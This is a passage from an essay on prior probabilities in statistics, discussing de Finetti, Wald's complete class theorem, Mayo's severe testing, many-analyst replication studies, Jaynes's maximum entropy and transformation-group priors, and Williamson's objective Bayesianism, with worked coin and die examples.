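A follower of Neyman would answer that nobody recommends this rule, since it would also reject 99% of good items. Neyman and Pearson wanted a test to have a low error rate and, subject to that, the best possible chance of detecting what it is meant to detect. But even if the inspector uses a proper test, one that passes 90% of good items and only 1% of defective ones, the proportion of defective items among those she accepts depends on what was in the series. If no items are good, she is again wrong 1% of the time, and everything she accepts is defective. If 1% are good, 52% of the accepted items are defective. If 10% are good, the figure is 9%, and if half are good, it is about 1%.

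Someone who buys an accepted item wants to know this last proportion, which depends on both the test's error rates and the proportion of good items in the series, the prior for any one item. A factory may have records of that prior, but de Finetti thought that without such records it could only be somebody's opinion. He admitted in the same paper that the constant uncertainty about whether prior probabilities exist, and how anyone could know or justify them, was a weak point of his own side. He thought this difficulty disappears once a person interprets them as her own beliefs, which cannot be unknown to her.

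### Wald's theorem

The inspector's example shows that a prior is sometimes needed. Wald's work seemed to show that a sensible person always acts as though she had one. The result was more striking because Wald, as Jaynes (1968) recalls in *Prior Probabilities*, had wanted a new foundation for statistics that would avoid the supposed mistakes of Bayes and Laplace.

Wald considered a person who makes an observation and then chooses an action, without knowing the true state of the world, θ. A decision rule δ assigns an action to every possible observation. Each action has a loss in each state, and the risk R(θ, δ) is the rule's average loss when the state is θ. A rule is inadmissible if some other rule has a risk that is never higher and is lower in at least one state. Otherwise it is admissible. So far there are no priors. If a person does have a prior π, she can average the risk over the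 states,

r(π, δ) = Σ π(θ) R(θ, δ)

and a rule that makes this average as small as possible is a Bayes rule for π. Wald's complete class theorem states that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior.

Suppose a coin is either fair or bent so that it lands heads 80% of the time. A person sees one toss and must guess whether the coin is fair or bent, losing one point if she is wrong. She has four rules to choose from, not counting those that pick among the four at random.

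| Rule | Risk if the coin is fair | Risk if the coin is bent |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess fair | 0 | 1 |
| Always guess bent | 1 | 0 |
| Guess bent after heads, fair after tails | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Guess fair after heads, bent after tails | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The rule in the bottom row is inadmissible, because following the toss in the natural way does equally well if the coin is fair and better if it is bent. The other three are admissible. Let q be a person's prior that the coin is fair. Her average loss is 1 − q if she always guesses fair, q if she always guesses bent, and 0.2 + 0.3q if she follows the toss. Following the toss is therefore best when q is between 2/7 and 8/13, or roughly 0.29 and 0.62. Below that range she should always guess bent, and above it always guess fair. So a rule in this example is best for some prior exactly when it is admissible.

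The general proof is easiest to picture for two states. Each rule is a point whose coordinates are its risks in the two states. Since a person may choose between rules at random, the points fill a convex region, and the admissible rules lie along its lower left edge. Through any point on that edge, one can draw a straight line with the whole region on one side. The slope of the line gives a weight to each state, and the weights, scaled to add up to one, are a prior for which that rule is best.

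With infinitely many states the theorem needs extra conditions, roughly that the set of states is closed and bounded (compact) and that risks change continuously from one state to the next. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) notes that without these conditions some admissible rules are not Bayes. A standard example is measuring the difference in weight between two objects, which could be any number, on a scale whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one gram. If the loss is the squared error, reporting the scale's reading is an admissible rule. But a person whose prior is a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of ten grams should report 100/101 of the reading, and a wider bell curve brings that fraction closer to one without reaching it. No proper prior would lead someone to report the exact reading, which requires an improper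 prior, spread evenly over all numbers, whose total is not one.

Wald dealt with such cases by widening the class to include limits of Bayes rules. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) reviews the results, including that, under suitable conditions, every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes rules whose priors each cover finitely many states. In 1974 de Finetti wrote simply that Bayesian methods give all the admissible rules and only those. He had confined himself to finite lists of hypotheses, which he regarded as a harmless simplification, and for a finite list he was right that Bayesian methods give all the admissible rules.

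### From a rule to a prior

De Finetti then drew on the American statistician Jerome Cornfield, whom he quoted at length. Cornfield argued that accepting admissibility is hard to reconcile with denying that unknown states have prior probabilities, because any admissible rule is the Bayes rule for some prior, and preferring it is formally the same as assigning that prior. De Finetti concluded that a person who refuses to state a prior will almost certainly end up with an inadmissible method, one she could have improved on. If by luck her method is admissible, then in his view she has adopted the opinion of a "nameless" Mr Somebody, who may not even exist, to avoid responsibility for a choice of her own.

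He added that admissible decisions can be inadmissible together. Suppose a firm makes two decisions about the coin in the table, always guessing fair for one and bent for the other. Each rule is admissible, but the firm makes exactly one mistake every time. If it followed the toss in both decisions, it would average one mistake with a fair coin and only 0.4 with a bent one. The two rules are inadmissible together because they reflect incompatible opinions about the same coin.

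De Finetti had the same objection to the minimax method, under which a person chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case risk. With the losses above, the minimax rule is a random mixture of following the toss and always guessing fair, which is best only for someone whose prior for a fair coin is 8/13. If calling a fair coin bent loses two points instead of one, the minimax rule is best only for someone whose prior is 4/9, even though the coin is the same.

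This is a good argument for keeping one's decisions consistent. As an argument that everybody holds a prior, it has several weaknesses.

Admissibility is a very low standard. A person who estimates a coin's bias as 0.5 whatever she sees is using an admissible rule, because no rule that ever reports anything else can match it when the coin is exactly fair. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* explains why in general: a rule is always admissible if it is the only Bayes rule for some prior. Here that prior is Paul's certainty that the coin is fair. A frequentist can reasonably object that if a rule that ignores all the data can be admissible, admissibility is little help in choosing a method.

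A rule also doesn't reveal a single prior. Anybody who follows the toss could have a prior from 0.29 to 0.62. If calling a fair coin bent loses two points, the range becomes 0.17 to 0.44. An observer who sees only the rule cannot separate opinion from stakes, the same difficulty that Nau's farmer raised about bets.

Sometimes the matching prior is one that nobody could hold. Suppose a statistician estimates a coin's bias by the observed frequency of heads, so she reports 0.8 after eight heads in ten tosses. Under squared-error loss, this rule is admissible and the conditions of Wald's theorem hold, so it must be a Bayes rule for some prior. But it is a Bayes rule only for priors that give all their probability to coins that always land heads and coins that always land tails. If a prior gives any probability to biases in between, its best estimates are less spread out than the observed frequencies.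 Someone who held one of the matching priors would be certain that eight heads in ten tosses could not happen.

That prior also shows that a Bayes rule can be inadmissible. A rule that reports the frequency, except that it gives 0.9 after one head and 0.1 after nine heads, is a Bayes rule for the same prior because the prior gives those results zero probability. Yet swapping the two reports would never do worse and would usually do better.

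De Finetti could reply that the frequency is the limit of Bayesian estimates as the weight of the prior shrinks to zero. A person whose prior is worth a hundredth of an imaginary head and a hundredth of an imaginary tail would report 0.799 after the eight heads, almost the same as the frequency. But after a single head she would give probability 0.99 to another. A statistician who reports the frequency therefore acts very nearly like someone with an extreme opinion, and she might usefully ask whether she shares it. She can answer no, because after one toss she would decline to bet at 99 to 1 and would say that one toss is too few for an estimate. A nurse who follows a hospital protocol also acts as if she had some prior about each patient, but she may have no opinion at all. Wald's theorem shows that a prior would justify the protocol, but it doesn't show that the nurse or anyone else holds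 that prior.

Some Bayesians doubt that people have the priors de Finetti asked for. Gelman, in *U-PHIL*, thinks de Finetti's approach is impossible in practice, because a person who could write down a prior she really believed could just as well look at the data and write down her posterior. De Finetti did not insist on starting from the prior, and he liked a device from the statisticians I. J. Good and Leonard Savage for judging someone's claim to an extraordinary power. Instead of guessing a prior, you ask how many successes in a row would bring you to even odds. If the claim is to predict coin tosses and your answer is twenty, your prior is about one in a million. The device works well for one claim and one number, but Gelman's doubt is harder to answer for a model with dozens of parameters, about which few people have any opinion.

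### Guarantees that hold for every prior

Jaynes gives an example in which ignoring prior information leads to an absurd result. Suppose we know that some quantity is at most 6. A conventional analysis that leaves this fact out may well give a best estimate of 8 and a shortest 90% confidence interval from 7 to 9, which contains only impossible values. If the prior gives no probability to values above 6, the posterior cannot give them any either.

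Neyman's guarantee survives this example. His method ensures that, for each possible true value θ, the interval will contain θ with a probability C(θ) of at least 0.9. A person with any prior π will therefore give the interval, before she sees the data, a probability of success of

Σ π(θ) C(θ) ≥ 0.9

So every coherent person, whatever her opinions, must be at least 90% sure beforehand that the interval will contain the true value. Once she sees that it runs from 7 to 9, she knows that it does not. The guarantee is independent of priors only before anyone sees the data.

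Because the limit is a fact, not an opinion, a frequentist can also put it into her model and consider only values up to 6. Jaynes called his case extreme for that reason. He thought it more dangerous to ignore less certain information, such as knowing that values above 6 are very unlikely, because the conventional answer is then just as wrong but no longer looks absurd. His complaint about what conventional methods leave out is serious, but it doesn't support the idea that they contain a hidden prior.

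De Finetti defended results that hold for every prior. In the 1951 paper he said that nobody is entitled to forbid research into them, and proposed only to describe them differently. Where Neyman would say that a result holds whatever the value of the parameter, de Finetti would say that it holds whatever a person's opinion about the parameter. He called this a "multisubjective" theory. It also covers intermediate cases, in which a group of people with different priors looks for a rule that suits all of them. If they are guessing about the coin in the table and all their priors lie between 0.29 and 0.62, they can agree to follow the toss without settling who is right. On his account, the usual theory is the extreme case, where the group includes every possible opinion, and its conclusions are weak because so many people have to accept them. Narrowing the range of opinions makes the conclusions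 stronger.

### Fisher's tea and Mayo's tests

Fisher did not want to assign probabilities to hypotheses, and his best-known example tests one without doing so. A lady says that she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four of each kind, and gives them to her in random order. If she cannot taste any difference, her chance of picking out the right four is 1 in 70. That chance comes from the random order and does not depend on anyone's opinion of the lady. If she gets all the cups right, either she has some ability or something rare has happened.

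De Finetti would have said that 1/70 is an opinion too, since it assumes the shuffling made all orders equally probable. Hardly anyone would dispute that opinion, whereas people might well disagree about the lady's ability, which Fisher had left out of his calculation. Anyone who asks how probable it is that she can taste the difference needs a prior. If the only alternative to guessing is a perfect palate, a person who started with a probability of one half ends up at 0.986, and one who started at one in a thousand ends up at 0.065.

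In 1974 de Finetti blamed much of the confusion in statistics on the demand to "accept" or "reject" a hypothesis. He compared it to a rule against mentioning degrees of temperature, so that people must call a glass of water either infinitely cold or infinitely hot. The complaint is fair to some uses of tests, but less so to Fisher's probability of 1 in 70, which is a matter of degree.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed this side of the argument furthest. In *Does statistics have an ontology?* (2013), she holds that a hypothesis earns acceptance by passing tests that would very probably have exposed its flaws. She thinks the strength of such support is not a probability and does not obey the probability rules. On her account, de Finetti's inspector can be faulted without any prior, because accepting every hundredth item is not a test. A defective item in that position would pass as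 easily as a good one.

De Finetti's claim is harder to defend when the inspector has a proper test. In the all-defective series, every item she accepts is defective, even though each has passed a test that 99% of defective items fail. If someone knows the proportion of good items, a severe tester can use it, because it is an ordinary frequency. If nobody does, she can report the test's error rates and decline to say how probable it is that a particular item is good. Mayo has no objection to stopping there, and adds that her approach was never meant to supply a logic of inference. De Finetti would reply that the buyer must still decide whether to pay for the item, and that the decision will depend on the buyer's opinion of it, even if nobody writes down a number. They disagree about what statistics is for. De Finetti is right that data alone cannot give the probability of a hypothesis, but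 he has not shown that people who never ask for that probability are using a prior.

Mayo also asks what a prior is supposed to be. She finds that many Bayesians now treat it as a mathematical device for getting a posterior, and that some propose to test it, which is hard to understand if it does not stand for anything. This objection does not apply to de Finetti, who said explicitly that a prior represents a person's degrees of belief.

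### Hypotheses left off the list

Before a statistician can test or estimate anything, she has to decide which hypotheses to consider. De Finetti thought this choice depends on prior opinion, even in methods that officially use none. Statisticians who refuse to assign priors call the hypotheses on their list the only possible ones, but he suspected that they had left out the ones they thought improbable. He considered this more arbitrary and more dangerous than giving such hypotheses a small probability. Egon Pearson, from the opposing camp, conceded that statisticians choose the class of hypotheses by intuitive personal judgement.

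The danger is real, because under Bayes' theorem a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the data. But Bayesians leave out hypotheses too. Anna's flat prior covers only coins with a constant bias, so it excludes Rosa's conjuror. Leaving out a hypothesis also does not always express an opinion about it. A statistician may not have thought of it or may have been unable to do the calculation, and she may later check whether the data look like anything her model could have produced. De Finetti's argument does show that a judgement comes before the data in every analysis, but that judgement is often about the model rather than the probability of the hypothesis of interest.

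### Many analysts, one data set

Researchers have since tried to measure how much such judgements matter by giving the same data and question to many teams working separately. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), an early study of this kind, 29 teams (61 analysts) tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. The data covered 2,053 players and every referee they had met in their professional careers. The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that the odds of a red card are twice as high for players with the darkest skin as for those with the lightest. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

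The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or height. Leaving out a control variable amounts to assuming that it makes no difference, which is the kind of judgement de Finetti had in mind when he wrote about lists of hypotheses. The four teams that used a Bayesian method still had to make such judgements, and their estimates were 0.96, 1.10, 1.31 and 1.71.

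Before they saw the data, the team leaders rated how likely it was that referees favour light-skinned players. These ratings were only weakly related to their later results (rank correlation 0.14, 95% interval −0.25 to 0.49), though with only 29 teams the study could have missed a moderate link. By the end of the project, the correlation between their beliefs and results had risen to 0.41. Silberzahn and colleagues think the analysts were mostly changing their beliefs to fit their results.

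The red-card data left the analysts an unusual amount of freedom, so they may be a bad example. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and a large group of collaborators (2026) report a much broader test in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. They took one claim from each of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018, and 457 analysts produced 504 new analyses of the original data. Only 34% of the new estimates came within 0.05 of the original on a common scale (Cohen's d, which measures a difference in standard deviations), and 57% came within 0.20. The conclusions held up better. Analysts agreed with the original claim in 74% of the new analyses, found no effect or could not tell in 24%, and found the opposite in 2%. For 34 of the 100 studies, every analyst agreed with the original claim. Analysts who rated their own expertise highly were no closer to the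 original results than the others. The original analysis was therefore often one reasonable choice among several, but the study did not test whether the analysts' prior opinions explained their choices.

The best evidence that opinions do shape such choices comes from a third project, and it is disputed. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) re-examined an experiment in which 71 teams, with 158 researchers, estimated 1,253 models from the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The organisers had asked the researchers beforehand whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Teams in favour of immigration tended to find that it raises support, while teams against it tended to find the opposite. The raw differences were small but became large once the analysis accounted for the researchers'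 academic disciplines. Five decisions about how to set up the models explained about two thirds of the gap.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers but argued that they depend on a coding error, which in effect dropped 80 estimates by four teams that contradicted the hypothesis. When they restored those estimates, the effect was no longer significant. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* adds that the link was absent in 81 of the 84 versions of the analysis that they tried. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was any error and stand by their conclusions. An effect that appears only with particular control variables is weak evidence, whoever is right about the coding.

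Even if the effect is real, it would not be an example of what de Finetti meant by prior opinion. A person's view on whether immigration laws should be tougher is an opinion about policy, not her probability that immigration reduces support for social programmes. Borjas and Breznau also had a measure of how far each team believed the hypothesis beforehand, and adding it to the analysis left their results unchanged. They claim to have found that researchers reach the conclusions that suit their politics. De Finetti condemned this, calling it incorrect, and usually dishonest, to choose a prior because it leads to a decision that one prefers for other reasons.

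## Jaynes's view: the same information must give the same prior

De Finetti condemned people who choose a prior to suit a conclusion, but he had no rule for working out which prior they should have held instead. Jaynes tried to supply one in his 1968 paper. He agreed with de Finetti that priors are unavoidable, and he relied on the same theorem of Wald's. De Finetti concluded that a person should openly acknowledge her opinion, but Jaynes thought too much depended on the prior for it to rest on opinion.

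### The case against personal priors

Jaynes complained that Savage and his followers offer many priors for a single state of knowledge and say that people may reasonably differ. He thought the most elementary consistency rules this out. He believed personal probability belongs to psychology and has no place in applied statistics.

Jaynes thought that if an engineer has calculated the stresses in a machine and measured its rate of wear, her view of its reliability is worth as much as a random experiment. But he thought a statistician should then use the stresses and the wear themselves, not her opinion. This works if the engineer can list what she knows, but a subjectivist will point out that much of an expert's experience cannot be written down.

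Jaynes also questioned the usual distinction between likelihoods and priors. Most statisticians regard the probability that a fair coin gives eight heads in ten tosses as public, and a prior for the coin's bias as private, because they think of the first as a frequency. Jaynes replied that almost nobody checks such frequencies by experiment. He thought they seem public because everyone accepts one theory for calculating them, while there is no accepted theory for calculating priors. If he was right, an accepted theory of priors would remove the difference.

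Jaynes granted that a prior is "subjective" in the sense that it describes what somebody knows and can't be measured by examining the coin. But it need not depend on who that person is. Similarly, a detective's count of the suspects she cannot yet rule out describes her knowledge, not the culprit, and changes when she finds a new clue, but two detectives with the same clues should arrive at the same number.

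Jaynes's central demand is that two problems with the same prior information be given the same priors. He thought this so hard to dispute that it might look empty. He also stated it for two people, but his calculations use the version about problems. Anna and Clara could satisfy that version by each using her own prior for every stranger's coin, and they would still disagree with each other. To make them agree, Jaynes needs the stronger premise that the information alone determines the prior. The only convincing way to defend that premise is to show how to get the prior from the information, which is what he tried to do.

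### Rules without starting values

Suppose a person knows that a die has six faces, and nothing she knows distinguishes one face from another. Swapping the labels on faces 1 and 2 creates a new problem. The old face 1 is now face 2, so the probability of face 1 in the old problem must equal the probability of face 2 in the new one. But her information is the same in both problems, so by Jaynes's demand she must also give face 2 the same probability in both. Faces 1 and 2 therefore have equal probabilities in the old problem. The same argument works for any other pair, so each face gets probability 1/6.

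This is the principle of indifference again, but she now asks whether swapping the labels would change anything she knows, rather than whether she is "equally undecided" between the faces. Jaynes called this indifference between problems rather than between events, and it partly answers the complaint that the principle is circular.

The probability rules alone cannot produce the 1/6. Jaynes took those rules from a theorem that the American physicist Richard Cox published in 1946. Without using bets, Cox assumed that the plausibility of a statement, given some information, is a number. He also assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibilities of A and of B given A. He argued that any consistent system of this kind is ordinary probability on a different scale, just as Fahrenheit is Celsius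 on a different scale.

Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, points out that Cox's two main assumptions are not enough to prove his theorem, and finds the extra assumptions that complete the proof rather strong and arguably unnatural. Even if the proof is sound, the theorem provides no starting probabilities. Caticha (2008), in *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics*, explains that the rules let a person work out the probabilities of complex statements from those of simpler ones, but leave open how to assign the probabilities of the simplest.

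A later theorem does provide numbers. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) starts from the requirement that a logic of plausibility preserve certain features of ordinary logic. It derives Laplace's definition of probability, in which the "cases" are the ways of making the simplest statements true or false. But if each of eleven tosses is a separate statement, and the only information is a record of the first ten, two cases remain. Whatever the first ten tosses were, heads on the eleventh has a probability of one half, which is Paul's answer. To learn from the coin, a person must include some connection between the tosses in her premises.

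### Maximum entropy

A person often knows something that favours some possibilities over others. Jaynes confined himself to information he called testable, meaning that there is a definite procedure for checking whether any proposed prior agrees with it. "The quantity is less than 6" is testable, because the priors that agree with it are those that give no probability to 6 or more. A known average is testable too. His example of untestable information is that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that the quantity might be greater than 100. If Jones is shrewd, his pleasure is relevant, but nobody can say exactly which priors it excludes. Most of what Anna and Clara know about strangers and their coins is untestable in this way.

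Many priors usually agree with a piece of testable information. Jaynes's rule is to choose the one with the greatest entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possibility. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, showed in 1948 that only this formula meets a few reasonable conditions on a measure of uncertainty. It is zero if one possibility is certain, and greatest if all are equally probable, so a person with no information at all gets the principle of indifference. For Jaynes, the prior with the greatest entropy is the one that assumes least beyond what the person knows.

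Suppose that she knows the average F of some function f of the outcome. She then has to make H as large as possible while keeping Σ pᵢ f(xᵢ) = F and the total probability at one. At the maximum, no small transfer of probability that respects both conditions can raise H, and this requires log pᵢ to rise or fall in a straight line with f(xᵢ). The solution is therefore an exponential,

pᵢ = exp(λ f(xᵢ)) / Z

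where Z is the sum of the exponentials over all the outcomes, and λ (not Carnap's λ) is whatever number makes the average equal F.

A fair die averages 3.5. Suppose a person knows only that a particular die averages 4.0. The function f is then the number on the face, so each face must be more probable than the one before it by a constant factor of about 1.19. The table compares this distribution with two others.

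| Distribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All faces equal | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 3.5 | 1.792 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.103 | 0.123 | 0.146 | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.247 | 4.0 | 1.749 |
| Faces 2 to 6 equal | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 4.0 | 1.609 |

The distribution in the bottom row also fits the average, but anyone who adopted it would be certain, without evidence, that the die never lands on one.

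Jaynes supported the rule with a counting argument. If 1,000 rolls of a die average exactly 4, many combinations of totals are possible, and some can occur in far more orders than others. The maximum-entropy totals for faces one to six are 103, 123, 146, 174, 207 and 247, which can occur in about 10⁵⁹ times as many orders as 200 each of the faces from two to six. For large numbers of rolls, the maximum-entropy frequencies are always the ones that can occur in the most orders. Jaynes inferred that they are overwhelmingly the most likely, provided that the person's information includes everything that constrains the die.

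The argument gives every sequence of rolls equal weight, which de Finetti regarded as an opinion like any other. It also treats the average as a fact about future rolls. Someone who knows only that past rolls averaged 4.0 must judge that future rolls will resemble them before using that figure.

A weak constraint changes the estimate very little. In Jaynes's example, an impurity atom may sit at any of many sites in a crystal. X-ray experiments have shown that the average of cos(kx), which varies between −1 and 1 along the crystal, is 0.3. His estimate of sin²(kx) is then 0.48, compared with 0.50 given no information, and its standard deviation is 0.35. If the average had been 0.95, the estimate would have been 0.09 and the standard deviation 0.12. So a person who uses the method can judge from the standard deviation how well her information supports a prediction.

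### When the prediction fails

Suppose someone keeps rolling the die and the average stays at 4, but it never lands on one. The maximum-entropy prediction was wrong. Jaynes thought that a lasting failure like this means that a constraint she did not know about is at work, and that the way the prediction fails is a clue to what the constraint is. In this case, she might examine the die and find that somebody has painted over the one.

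Jaynes concluded that maximum entropy is most useful when its predictions fail, and he believed that physicists had already made a great discovery in this way. The American physicist J. Willard Gibbs used a distribution of the same exponential form to predict the heat properties of matter from the average energy of its molecules. By 1900 physicists knew that some of these predictions were wrong and that real systems always had lower entropy than the theory predicted. The missing constraint was that energy comes only in separate levels. Max Planck found it for radiation, Albert Einstein and Peter Debye for solids, and Niels Bohr for single atoms.

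Critics may distrust a rule whose defenders can blame any failure on missing information. Jaynes replied that the same is true of the ordinary theory of coin tossing. If a coin's long-run frequency of heads disagrees with the calculation, people blame the assumed bias or the assumed independence of the tosses rather than probability theory. The reply is fair, but it means that a person learns whether she had the right information only after testing her predictions. The quantum example also suggests a limit to the rule. Energy levels changed the list of possible states, as the painted face did for the die, and a person has to supply that list before she can maximise entropy.

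Jaynes also derived the usual formula for independent coin tosses from maximum entropy. If a person knows only that the expected number of heads in n tosses is np, the distribution with the greatest entropy gives each sequence with r heads the probability pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ. He explained that someone with no information about connections between the tosses should not assume any. But someone who uses this distribution learns nothing about the next toss from the earlier ones. To learn the coin's bias θ, she needs a prior over all its possible values from 0 to 1, and for that Jaynes needed a second method.

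### Continuous quantities need a background measure

A die has six faces to spread probability over, but a length or a bias has infinitely many possible values, and what counts as an even spread depends on how a person describes them, since a flat prior for the side of a square is not flat for its area. Jaynes treated a continuous quantity as the limit of a list of separate points, packed more and more closely. The entropy then becomes

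H = −∫ p(x) log [p(x) / m(x)] dx

where m(x) is a background measure, proportional to how densely the points are packed near x. The solution is the same exponential as before, multiplied by m(x). Its content no longer depends on whether the person works with sides or areas, because m changes along with p.

If she has no constraints, the exponential disappears and her prior is proportional to m(x). The background measure is therefore the prior of someone who knows nothing about x except its range, and maximum entropy cannot supply it. Many Bayesians would have said that nobody is ever completely ignorant. Jaynes answered that rejecting the idea of complete ignorance for that reason would be as absurd as rejecting Euclid's geometry because physical points do not exist.

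Jaynes defined complete ignorance by asking which changes to a problem would leave a person's state of knowledge the same. If she knows nothing about where something is, moving the origin of the coordinates doesn't change what she knows, so Jaynes's principle requires her to keep the same prior. Mathematicians call a collection of such changes a transformation group.

### Priors from transformation groups

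**A location.** Suppose a person wants to find a pipe buried somewhere beneath an endless straight road, and μ is its distance from a milestone. If she measures from another milestone b metres further back, the distance becomes μ + b. Let f be her prior for the old distance and g her prior for the new one. They describe the same opinion about the same pipe, so g(μ + b) = f(μ). If she is completely ignorant of the location, the two problems look alike to her, so g and f must be the same function. Hence

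f(μ + b) = f(μ) for every b

and f must be constant. The flat prior is correct here.

**A scale.** Suppose instead that she is ignorant of the size of something, such as the typical error σ of a balance. A change of units turns σ into aσ. It also stretches every interval by a factor of a, which thins out the density, so a·g(aσ) = f(σ). If changing the units makes no difference to her, g and f are again the same function, and

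a·f(aσ) = f(σ) for every a

Setting σ = 1 gives f(a) = f(1)/a, so her prior is proportional to 1/σ. This prior gives the range from 1 to 10 grams the same weight as the range from 10 to 100. Jaynes found the same prior for a rate, such as the number of clicks per second from a radioactive source, by imagining two observers whose watches run at different speeds. Jeffreys had already recommended 1/σ for any quantity that must be positive. Jaynes thought the rule holds because σ is a scale, not because it is positive.

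**An unknown success rate.** For the bias of a coin, or the success rate of any repeated trial, Jaynes imagined a large population of people who have read different newspapers and so hold different probabilities θ that the trial will succeed. All of them then receive one new piece of evidence, which is a times as probable if the trial will succeed as if it will fail. By Bayes' theorem each person moves to

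θ′ = aθ / (1 − θ + aθ)

If a = 2, someone with a probability of 0.5 moves to 0.67, and someone at 0.8 moves to 0.89. Jaynes said that the population is in total confusion if the evidence leaves the overall distribution of opinions unchanged.

Jaynes solved this condition with a differential equation, but there is a shortcut. In terms of the odds θ/(1 − θ), the evidence multiplies everybody's odds by a, which adds the same amount to the logarithm of everybody's odds. A distribution that no such shift can change must be flat in the logarithm of the odds, for the same reason as with the pipe. In terms of θ, it is

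f(θ) ∝ 1 / [θ(1 − θ)]

which puts most of its weight near 0 and 1. This is the least secure of his derivations. The members of the population have opinions about a single trial, whereas a statistician wants a prior for a bias that she will learn from many trials, and Jaynes gets from one to the other by asking the reader to imagine that the population merges into a single mind.

After eight heads in ten tosses, this prior gives heads on the next toss a probability of 0.8, the observed frequency, where Anna gives 0.75. It also gives extreme answers after very little evidence, which Jaynes welcomed. If a chemist finds an unlabelled compound in a jar and one small sample dissolves in water, she will conclude that the rest would dissolve too. Under Laplace's rule of succession, she should give the next sample only a 2/3 probability of dissolving.

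A single head would not justify the same confidence about a coin, because everyone knows that coins can land tails. One success and one failure turn Jaynes's prior into Anna's flat prior, so he reinterpreted the flat prior as the right one for a person who knows only that both results are possible. But people know more than that about coins, and little of what they know is testable, so Jaynes's method does not determine which prior either woman should have for a stranger's coin.

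All three of these priors are improper, because their totals are infinite. Jaynes accepted that nobody is so ignorant of a scale that it could as easily be the size of an atom as the size of a galaxy. He regarded the priors as background measures to which a person should add whatever testable information she has. If she knows, for example, that the differences in weight between some objects average zero with a standard deviation of ten grams, maximum entropy with a flat background measure gives her a bell curve with that spread, which is a proper prior.

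The method determines the prior only as far as the person's assumptions allow. If she is ignorant of the scale but assumes nothing about the location, her prior is k(μ)/σ, where k can be any function. Jaynes used a change of position to settle a well-known puzzle about random chords of a circle, but he claimed only that his methods work where the information is testable and the problem suggests a definite group of changes. For such problems, he thought that priors had become as objective as likelihoods. They are objective in the sense that two people who agree on the group and the constraints must have the same prior, but people may still disagree about whether moving the origin or changing the units leaves their knowledge the same.

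### Chances and the Principal Principle

Jaynes based priors on information of any testable kind. Many philosophers who believe in chances give them a special place. Lewis, who devised the betting argument for conditionalization, stated the connection in 1980 and called it the Principal Principle:

P(A | the chance of A is x) = x

If a person is sure that a coin has a 0.3 chance of landing heads, she should give heads a probability of 0.3, even if she knows that the last five tosses all landed heads. Past tosses bear on the next one only through its chance. Lewis made an exception for evidence that bears on the outcome in some other way, such as a reliable report of how the coin landed.

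If she doesn't know the chance, the principle makes her probability an average of the possible chances, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. Someone who thinks a coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails gives heads a probability of 1/2. But the principle does not determine the weights, so Anna, Clara and Paul could all follow it and still have different priors for the coin's chance of heads.

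De Finetti did not need the principle, because he thought there were no chances to match. His representation theorem gives the same averages to anyone who judges the tosses exchangeable. *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (2018) suggests an intermediate position, in which a chance need only be a best estimate of a frequency, agreed on by several people, and anyone who knows that estimate should use it. De Finetti could accept this advice and still call the agreement a shared opinion.

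Williamson (2022), in *Bayesianism from a philosophical perspective and its application to medicine*, observes that Bayesian philosophers routinely recommend principles of this kind. He counts the use of these principles as one sign that they have diverged from Bayesian statisticians.

### Williamson's three norms

Williamson, in *Objective Bayesianism*, builds chances into a modern version of the view. He gives three norms for a person's degrees of belief:

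1. They should obey the probability rules.
2. They should fit what she has established about the chances.
3. Otherwise they should be as non-committal as possible, and come close to 0 or 1 only where the other norms force them to.

In practice, the third norm is close to maximum entropy. Williamson defends the norm with the argument about worst-case penalties that Elliot rejected on de Finetti's behalf.

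Williamson's second norm allows a person who has established that the chance lies in some set to hold any degree of belief in that set, or any average of its members. If she knows that a coin's chance of heads is either 0.3 or 0.9, she may hold any probability between 0.3 and 0.9. The least committal is 0.5, even though she is sure that the chance is not 0.5. If she knows only that the chance is at least 0.7, her probability should be 0.7.

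Suppose a person applies the norms to the stranger's coin, using a 95% confidence interval to establish where the chance lies. After eight heads in ten tosses, the interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.97. It includes one half, so her probability for heads on the next toss should be 0.5, as if she had seen no tosses. After 80 heads in 100, the interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.87, and her probability should be 0.71. With an 80% interval, her probability after the original ten tosses would have been 0.55. Nothing about the coin determines which confidence level she should use, so somebody has to choose it.

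Objective Bayesians also disagree about what being non-committal means. *Equivocation for the Objective Bayesian* (2015) recommends spreading probability evenly over the possible chances and then averaging them. If a coin's chance of heads is known only to be between 0.6 and 0.9, averaging gives 0.75, while Williamson chooses 0.6, the permitted value closest to one half. *Invariant Equivocation* shows that averaging amounts to taking the centre of mass of all the beliefs that the evidence permits. Two people with the same evidence about the coin could therefore both try to commit themselves as little as possible and still differ by 0.15.

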